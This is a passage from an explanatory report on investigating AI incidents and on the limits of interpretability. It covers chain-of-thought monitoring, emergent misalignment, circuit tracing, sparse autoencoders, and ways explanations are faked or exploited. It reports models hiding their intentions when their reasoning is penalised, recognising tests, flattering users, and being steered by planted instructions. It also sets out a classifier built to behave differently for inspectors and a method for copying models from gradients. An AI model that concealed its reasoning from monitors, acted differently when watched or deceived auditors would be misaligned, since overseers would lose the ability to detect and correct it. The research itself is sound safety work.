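That is only slightly below 50%. A transcript that does mention the line is far more informative, although a model can also cite a reason that had little effect on its output. A replay without the line would be a better test in either case.

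*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to using hints to measure faithfulness. It argues that a transcript can faithfully reflect a model's reasoning without mentioning the hint, and that checking for certain words can mislead. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a false account, but an investigator could still miss the cause of an incident if the transcript omits an attacker's instruction.

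The exact percentages are also uncertain. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 follow-up on thirty models, could not reproduce the figures for R1. This may be partly due to the AI model used to judge whether a transcript admits to using the hint. An older judge scored the same transcripts as far less faithful than a newer one did. The follow-up also disputes statements in Anthropic's system cards that recent Claude models no longer use such hints often enough to test. It found that they still do, though less often than the older models.

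In the follow-up, the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. This could cast doubt on METR's conclusions, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. However, METR had the full text of the reasoning, while OpenAI gives the public only summaries, so the follow-up may partly be measuring what the summaries leave out.

A more important difference between a quiz and the Hugging Face attack is that a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, while an agent that plans for days probably can't avoid leaving some trace of its work in the transcript. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, bases much of its case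 for monitoring transcripts on the traces that longer tasks leave. It calls the method a "fragile" opportunity because changes in how developers train models could make the transcripts less informative.

Later work supports the view that chain-of-thought monitoring is useful but fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning could be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that current models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when told it was being monitored. Larger models had more control, but all the models had less when they reasoned for longer. These results are reassuring about deliberate concealment, but a model can also leave out what influenced it without intending to.

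Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by penalising or grading it during training. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

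*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The transcript may leave out the relevant information, it may present it in a form nobody can follow, or the reader may misunderstand a clear transcript. METR's problems with its analysis agents were partly of the third kind. The paper describes missing information as the most serious problem, especially as new models get better at working without written reasoning. It also reports that training for monitorability can make transcripts more informative, but nobody has yet established how well the gains last through further training or attempts to evade monitoring.

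### Patches, rollbacks and filters

Engineers who patch conventional software can read the code to see what else depends on the lines they change. In a neural network, the same weights help produce many behaviours, and nobody has a reliable list of which ones. Ezell and colleagues mention research in which targeted edits to a model unexpectedly made it worse on other tasks.

The simplest alternative is to go back to an earlier version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew it within days, which required only a saved copy of the previous model and a way to notice that the new one was worse.

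Finding the cause was harder. OpenAI had changed how it used user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later suggested, in a statement quoted by Ezell and colleagues, that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". This was still only a hypothesis, even though OpenAI had the model, the training data and the logs.

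In principle, OpenAI could test the hypothesis without looking inside the model, by training a version with every possible combination of the changes. Three changes would require 2³ = 8 versions, counting the one with no changes, and ten would require 1,024. Testing each change separately would require fewer versions, but it would miss a problem that appears only when changes are combined, which is what OpenAI suspected. Better interpretability might narrow down the candidates, and I think this is how it could save the most time in an ordinary investigation.

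A rollback also loses any improvements from the update, and it doesn't help if the earlier versions have the same fault. According to METR, OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, two months before the attack. An earlier model might still have been safer, but it would not be obvious which version to choose.

Filters and rules are another quick repair. The owner of the payment agent could remove hidden text from emails, or require a person to approve any new account. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that automates some of this. When it detects an incident, it tries to contain the damage and restore a safe state, then generates a rule to prevent the same incident in future runs. The system did well in its evaluation with coding agents, but some of the incidents in its tests were irreversible, so it could not restore a safe state after them.

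A rule can only block the condition the investigator has identified. The model will still follow a hidden instruction if an attacker finds another way to deliver it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many other routes exist and how well the owner can limit what the agent can do.

### A feature behind broad misbehaviour

Retraining is meant to change the behaviour itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives the best example so far of using a model's internals to diagnose a fault that engineers can then repair.

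If developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, it can start behaving badly in general, a fault researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang and colleagues had the model from before and after the harmful training, and compared the two using a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks internal activity down into features:

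1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal the bad behaviour, and measured how much each of 2.1 million features had changed.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
3. They artificially strengthened each feature in the original model to see if it caused misbehaviour, then weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see if the misbehaviour decreased.
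4. They looked at the texts that activated the ten strongest features.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned versions. These tests replay the model's behaviour with one internal condition changed, so they give much better evidence of a cause than finding a feature that is active during the misbehaviour.

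It also suggests an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Training it on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, and that character also behaves badly in other ways.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature could raise misbehaviour in normal models to as much as 62%, or bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results strengthen the explanation and show that it isn't specific to GPT-4o.

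Wang and colleagues repaired the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code by training it further on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to remove almost all the misbehaviour on their main test. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, though that version was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained more common than normal even after more training.

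But this retraining did not use the toxic persona feature. An engineer who had never looked inside the model could have tried it, since good examples are an obvious remedy for a problem caused by bad ones. Weakening the feature directly also suppressed the misbehaviour, but Wang and colleagues allowed up to 10% of the answers to become incoherent, a rate that would be unacceptable in most products.

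The feature was more useful as a warning, because it was clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misbehaviour test. Misbehaviour appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the same test. A developer could therefore use the feature to look for problems before a release, and to check afterwards whether a repair had changed more than the test score.

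Wang and colleagues say this was an easy investigation. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it easily, and had copies of the model from just before and after a short, narrow round of training. There were also versions of GPT-4o from before and after its update, but that update combined several broader changes. The Hugging Face investigators didn't have access to the main model.

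### Opacity, missing logs and refused access

Nobody can say how often opacity is the main obstacle to finding the cause of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of incidents as "nascent". Ezell and colleagues point out that the public databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs or system details. The best-documented cases at least show what stopped the investigators:

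| Incident | Investigator | What remained unexplained | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | NTSB | Why the classifier did not recognise a pedestrian | Opacity, but it did not prevent a remedy |
| EchoLeak | Outsiders with public information | Whether Copilot misread the hidden command or knowingly obeyed it | Missing logs and documentation |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Which combination of changes caused the flattery | Opacity |
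| Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood | How the behaviour arose in training | Limited scope and no access to the main model |

Opacity was a serious obstacle only in the GPT-4o investigation, where the investigator was the developer, OpenAI, which had everything else it needed. This is probably because investigators who lack the logs or the model never get far enough for opacity to be their main problem. If METR had been able to rerun the main model and read its training records, it could have tested which conditions mattered, but it might still have ended up with an uncertain hypothesis, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

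How easily investigators can find the cause of a security incident also depends on how the attacker got in. An attack through an email or a web page leaves the malicious text in the logs, if anyone keeps them, and a replay can confirm what it did. An attack through the training data is much harder to trace. Investigators may reproduce the bad behaviour without knowing which of millions of documents caused it. Vetter and colleagues could link features to recurring kinds of stories, but an investigator would need to find the particular documents the attacker planted.

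On this evidence, I think most organisations would learn more from their next incident by keeping better logs than by buying interpretability tools. Logs are also more urgent, because a developer that keeps a copy of the model can examine it again in two years with better methods, but it can't recover a log it deleted after 30 days.

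## How much today's explanation methods reveal

Logs and replays can show what an AI system did and which conditions mattered. Requiring an explanation of *why* a model produced an output is realistic only if some method can find the reason. The two main kinds of method are feature attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations between input and output.

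### Dividing the credit for an output

Many attribution tools use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are features of the input, such as a loan applicant's income and address. Write v(S) for the model's output when it receives only the features in the set S. With n features in all, the credit for feature i is:

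φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. A feature's credit is therefore its average contribution over all possible orders.

Suppose a loan model gives an applicant 0 points for having neither feature A nor feature B, 10 for A alone, 20 for B alone and 50 for both.

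| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

A gets a credit of 20 and B gets 30, which add up to the full score of 50.

The score falls by 30 if this applicant loses A, but rises by 10 if someone with neither feature gains it. No single change to A moves the score by 20, which is A's Shapley value. The two features together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits those extra points equally between them.

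A second model could give 20 points for A alone, 30 for B alone and 50 for both. Its features don't interact, yet the credits are again 20 and 30. An applicant who lost A would drop 20 points under the second model and 30 under the first, so nobody could tell from the credits alone how many points the applicant would lose.

Attribution results also depend on how the tool runs a model "without" a feature, since most models need a value for every input. Suppose a model uses only income, and that in the bank's records an applicant's postcode perfectly predicts income. If the tool fills in a missing income with the best guess from the postcode, either feature alone can reproduce the score, so each gets half the credit, even though the model ignores the postcode. If the tool instead fills in the income of a random applicant, income gets all the credit. The first version describes patterns in the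 data and the second describes the model, but a bank could present either one as "the Shapley explanation". Neither version shows whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

The calculation is practical for a loan model with a few features. But twenty features form about a million possible sets, and a long chatbot prompt has far too many to evaluate, so tools for larger models estimate the credits from a sample of sets.

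Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods whose credits add up to the output and combine in a simple way when models are added together, including standard Shapley methods. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as how the output would respond to a change in one feature. They recommend deciding which question matters and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, much as an incident investigator would in a replay.

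### Explanations of scrambled networks

Explanations of image classifiers are usually heat maps highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. Some of these explanations depend surprisingly little on the model, whereas Shapley credits at least depend on its outputs.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A saliency map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal under this treatment. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomized the higher layers. They still outlined the objects in the picture, much as an edge detector would without any knowledge of the network. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test.

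Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that this result came partly from the choice of images and tasks, and used simpler tasks to show that some of the conclusions might not carry over. Passing the test is also only a minimal requirement. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on unwanted cues in the training images and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't already know the cue. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the model did not use.

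Nobody was trying to mislead the user in any of these experiments. Developers can easily produce a convincing heat map or table of attribution scores for nearly any model, so a rule that required only an explanation would be easy to satisfy. TC260 wants explanations that accurately reflect how the system produced its output. Attribution can't provide that because it leaves out everything between the input and the output.

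### Reading and decomposing internal activity

Mechanistic interpretability usually begins by recording a model's internal activity, which is a list of thousands of numbers for each piece of text at each layer. A probe can check this list for one property the researcher chose in advance. A "lens" is more open-ended because it translates the activity at a middle layer into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a recent lens that estimates how changes at each layer would affect later computation. They improved it by discarding positions in the text that gave noisy estimates, and it now reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

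It would be convenient if each number in the list stood for one concept, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It approximates the activity x as a sum of fixed directions d, each multiplied by a strength f:

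x ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

There may be millions of directions, but typically only a small number are active on any given word, because training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once as well as for reconstructing x inaccurately. Each direction is a "feature" in the mechanistic sense, which differs from the input features of a loan application. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

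No one has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder's features against. Even a summary of how readable the features are can mislead. If an autoencoder has 1,000 features, of which 990 are clear but very rarely active and ten are unintelligible but active on every word, the average feature is very readable, but most of what the model is doing at any moment isn't. For this reason, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published results on sparse autoencoders in 2025, recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

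Neurons may also be easier to read than assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that individual neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. When selected by both what activates them and what they contribute, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a trained classifier. If these results hold in the largest models, researchers could skip the decomposition for some purposes.

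### Tracing a circuit

A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published the most ambitious attempt so far to trace those steps in a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which replaces part of the model with something easier to interpret.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and layers that process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a tool called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the processing layers with readable features. They then drew a graph for a particular prompt, with a line from each active feature to every later feature it influenced. The influence along a line is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by a fixed weight, and the input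 to a later feature is the sum of its incoming lines. The method holds fixed the parts of the calculation that would cause interactions, so, unlike in the loan example, there is no bonus from interactions to divide up.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

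The two-step explanation was only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features produced the capitals of other states. These results are good evidence that the model used an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete.

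An explanation can also be true and still miss the main reason for an output. Lindsey and colleagues traced why a version of the model with the hidden objective from the auditing game answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for soup. The stronger influence was a tendency, created by training, to mention chocolate whenever food came up. The more obvious explanation, that the model was exploiting the reward model's supposed bias toward chocolate in recipes, was only a small part of the cause, because features for the reward model's biases contributed weakly. Even so, suppressing those features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". A small influence can decide the outcome when the alternatives are close, so the weights of the paths in the graph don't settle which path to call the reason.

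### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in the successful cases, what they found captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Explanation methods lose information at several stages. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This test was harder than average because they excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To explain a particular prompt, they add error terms that force the outputs to match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. The replacement model may also reach the same output through different computations.

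The full graph can have millions of lines even for a short prompt. Removing the least important parts cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The reduced graph still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of lines, which researchers group by hand into a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes.

The graphs also don't show why the attention layers moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and asked it to complete the rest. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, they think because it mainly affected where the model's attention went. This gap matters for security because an instruction hidden in an email does its damage by getting the model to attend to the wrong text.

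Lindsey and colleagues say that someone with practice can often see the overall picture within one or two hours, but needs more time to confirm it. That is a short time to spend investigating a serious incident, but the method would be far too slow to explain every answer a chatbot gives, even if it worked every time.

### Where simpler tools did better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, some of which used jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it. They left some jailbreaks and datasets out of the training examples to test how well each detector worked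 on unfamiliar requests.

An ordinary linear probe on the model's raw activity scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 would be perfect. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should rely less on accidental patterns in the data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of this line of research and suggested that the field had over-invested in it.

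In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result across many datasets. They couldn't find a way to consistently improve the performance of a set of simpler methods by adding autoencoders to it. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changing the prompt or retraining the model often controlled its behavior better than interpretability methods did.

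All of these tests favour simple tools in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for noticing something unexpected. Smith and colleagues found that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking at punctuation. Thanks to this finding, they fixed the data before running the comparison, in which the probe scored excellently and beat the autoencoders. (Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without autoencoders.) OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature was also an unexpected discovery made with a sparse autoencoder. Writing in another edition of *Circuits Updates* in June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called sparse autoencoders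 a valuable tool.

### Explanations in words

A newer method skips labelling features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in ordinary English, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Nobody knows what a piece of activity really encodes, so the descriptions can't be checked against a known correct answer. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

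The researchers score this as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activity)

A score of 0 means the second copy did no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 means it reconstructed the activity perfectly. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Researchers have already used the method to find the cause of a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. It still did so when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, which suggested that the word "vodka" was not the cause. In the descriptions of the model's internal activity, the user repeatedly appeared as a native Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" came up. This led the team to faulty training data in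 which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

The method also helped in the auditing game, where investigating agents that used it found the root cause of the model's hidden objective more often than agents with other tools. They didn't need the training documents, whose use had made the original result hard to interpret. This is the best evidence yet that looking inside a model can help by itself, although it comes from one model with a flaw that researchers planted.

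But the descriptions contain invented details. For example, a description of the model's activity as it reads about a historical dynasty might mention a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. To test one description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, converted the edited text back into activity, and inserted it while the model was writing a poem. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

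This method is a very good way to get ideas about what a model is doing, as long as someone checks them by other means. An invented detail about a king does little harm, but an invented reason for refusing a loan could end up in the bank's letter to the applicant.

### Is full understanding the right goal?

Three essays from the spring of 2025 set out the main positions on how far this research can go.

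Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own systems. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. His goal was something like a brain scan for AI that would reliably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought recent progress meant this could be achieved in five to ten years, but worried that extremely capable AI would arrive first. Anthropic therefore aimed to make interpretability methods that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei did not want governments to require such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do.

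In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that current tools make errors that are hard to measure, and that failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda did not think black-box testing would be reliable either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, since a deceptive model would then have to get past all of them.

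In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that a model which needs a vast number of weights to do its job probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person can grasp, just as meteorologists can't explain a storm by following each molecule. They also said that years of research had produced little of practical use. They preferred to find and adjust broad patterns of activity that correspond to things like honesty, without working out the circuits underneath. The programme they criticise is fairly small, with the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers according to *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research.

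Since then, the two best-known teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results on test tasks. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizing when it is being tested as an influence.

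Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's long-term agenda had been to decompose models into parts and understand their mechanisms fully, but that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One practical reason Lindsey gives is that investigators of recent incidents often need to know what was going on inside a model when it acted. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

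These decisions give Hendrycks and Hiscott some support, as does the linear probe that beat the autoencoders, which is close to the kind of tool they recommended. But they did not predict that both teams would continue with interpretability. The teams are continuing because they think partial understanding is already useful, and Lindsey thinks the need for it is growing. Amodei's case for urgency looks stronger than it did in 2025, but the 2027 target looks difficult. Nanda's position has held up best, though it was also the least ambitious of the three.

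In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed settling such arguments by judging interpretability on whether it leads people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise. The case of the faulty Russian training data passes this test easily. The "toxic persona" feature does less well, since the repair didn't depend on it. Orgad and colleagues say successes like these are a small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained about a lack of practical use. Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on journals and conferences, which reward new methods more than useful results, and partly on experiments with small models and artificial tasks.

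### Can anyone show that a dangerous mechanism is absent?

Researchers can give convincing evidence of a harmful mechanism by finding it and testing it by intervention. But meeting a security requirement would usually take some assurance that a model has no harmful mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method failed to find a problem, this would justify only "a very modest update" towards believing a model is safe.

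Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and uses a method that would find it 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. (The 25% is only for illustration, since insight into a quarter of prompts isn't the same as detecting a quarter of dangers.) If the method finds nothing, the probability becomes:

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

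The search has lowered the risk from 10% to 7.7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a method that misses fewer than about 0.9% of such mechanisms. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, showing a miss rate that low would require testing the method on about 330 models with planted mechanisms, and it would have to find every one. AuditBench has 56 models, and the best tool tested on it succeeded 58% of the time. The planted mechanisms would also have to resemble the ones that arise naturally or that a real attacker would use, and nobody can guarantee that.

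Explaining more of a model's activity doesn't solve this problem. The unit planted in the small network, h3 = max(0, x1 − 1), is inactive on the expected inputs, so a tool that learns from the network's activity on those inputs could explain 100% of the variance and still leave the unit out. In a language model, something dangerous could be in the 20–40% that the natural-language descriptions miss, but it could also be in a mechanism that was inactive on all the text the researchers used. Only a method that works from the weights could find such a mechanism, and for some networks the cryptographic results on backdoors rule out even that.

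Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. The model then scores lower on a test of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of such models with those of the originals and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Interpretability was useful here for disproving a claim that dangerous knowledge was gone, which is much easier than proving one.

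It is possible to prove that a network never behaves in a particular way if the network is small enough and the behaviour is precisely defined. For example, anyone can verify that h3 is zero for every x1 up to 1, including fractions that no one has tested, so it has no effect as long as the owner rejects larger inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, automated such proofs for networks with 300 units that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Nobody has to understand the network to use these proofs, but someone has to state precisely what must never happen, such as a particular piece of advice when another aircraft is in a particular position. The amount of computation can also grow very quickly with the size of the network. For a language model with billions of weights, it is far too large to carry out, and nobody has written a definition of "deceptive" or "dangerous"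 that a proof could check.

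## How explanations can be faked or exploited

Today's explanation methods can mislead even when everyone means well. Requiring companies to provide explanations may also weaken security, because a company can use an explanation to deceive the person who asked for it, and a truthful explanation can give an attacker useful information about the model or its training data. Disclosing more can expose a deception, but it also gives attackers more information.

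### A classifier that behaves differently for inspectors

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular attribution tools. Both take a real case, make many altered copies of it and see how the model's output changes. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies don't look much like real records. A model that can spot the copies can therefore treat them differently:

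e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record
e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks like an altered copy

Here f is a biased classifier that decides purely by race or gender, and ψ is a harmless one that ignores both. To build the detector, the researchers made altered copies of real records, as the tools do, then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the copies from the originals.

They tested the scheme on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often it worked on cases held back from training, when ψ used a single harmless feature.

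| Dataset | What f used | LIME ranked the harmless feature first | SHAP did not rank race or gender first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as f on all the held-back records. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with f on only 75% to 91% of them, because its detector sometimes misclassified real records as copies. A company that fools SHAP this way can therefore end up discriminating less than it intended.

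Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP did not help the inspector much. But classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an inspector might catch the company by using a tool it didn't expect. An even simpler check needs no explanation tool. To discriminate against real people, f has to behave badly on real records, and a count of past decisions by race would reveal this immediately. (A subtler bias would take more records to find.)

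The inspectors in this scheme had only black-box access. If they had the model's files, they might notice a detector that switches between two classifiers, although a company could train a single large network to do the same thing. Language models may not need a detector, since some already recognise tests.

### Choosing a favourable explanation

A company can also mislead people without rigging its model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may contest it. In the second case, the bank wants an explanation that nobody can challenge.

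People ask for explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help with any of these. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, only different reasonable ways of summarising how the inputs affected it. A bank explaining a decision to an applicant can choose the explanation method, its settings and the group of people the applicant is compared with. It also has some freedom over the exact form of the model.

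In one example, four explanation methods were applied to a single prediction about one person. SHAP pointed strongly to the first of 12 features, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. If a bank reported only one of these explanations, an applicant could hardly prove that it had lied.

This argument is strongest against attribution scores. Anyone who can run the model can check whether a statement such as "You would have received the loan if you earned €10,000 more" is true. But the bank could still make that true statement and leave out that a different postcode would also have changed the decision. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners who can test explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

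An outsider may also cause an AI agent to give a misleading explanation. Dykstra points out that anyone who can influence what an agent reads, for example by planting instructions in a document it retrieves, can steer how it interprets a situation. A security agent might then describe a dangerous firewall change as low-risk, as fluently as when it is right. If the operator accepts that explanation in place of evidence, it helps the attacker.

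### Copying a model from its explanations

Truthful explanations create a different risk because they can reveal the model itself. Many heat maps are based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that when a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model.

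A network with a hidden layer takes more work. The textbook network from the beginning, y = h1 − 2·h2, shows the idea:

| x1 + x2 | Active units | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | (0, 0) |
| Between 0 and 1 | h1 | (1, 1) |
| Above 1 | h1 and h2 | (−1, −1) |

The gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. At x1 + x2 = 1 it jumps by (−2, −2), which is h2's contribution, a weight of 1 on each input multiplied by −2. An attacker can find each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, then use a few ordinary outputs to work out on which side of the jump the unit is active.

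Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this approach recovers a slightly different class of one-hidden-layer networks with a number of queries proportional to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units. This number doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has, whereas without gradients it has to grow with the number of inputs too.

They also trained copies of larger networks to match both the outputs and the gradients of the originals. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after ten queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the input, a method called SmoothGrad, made practically no difference.

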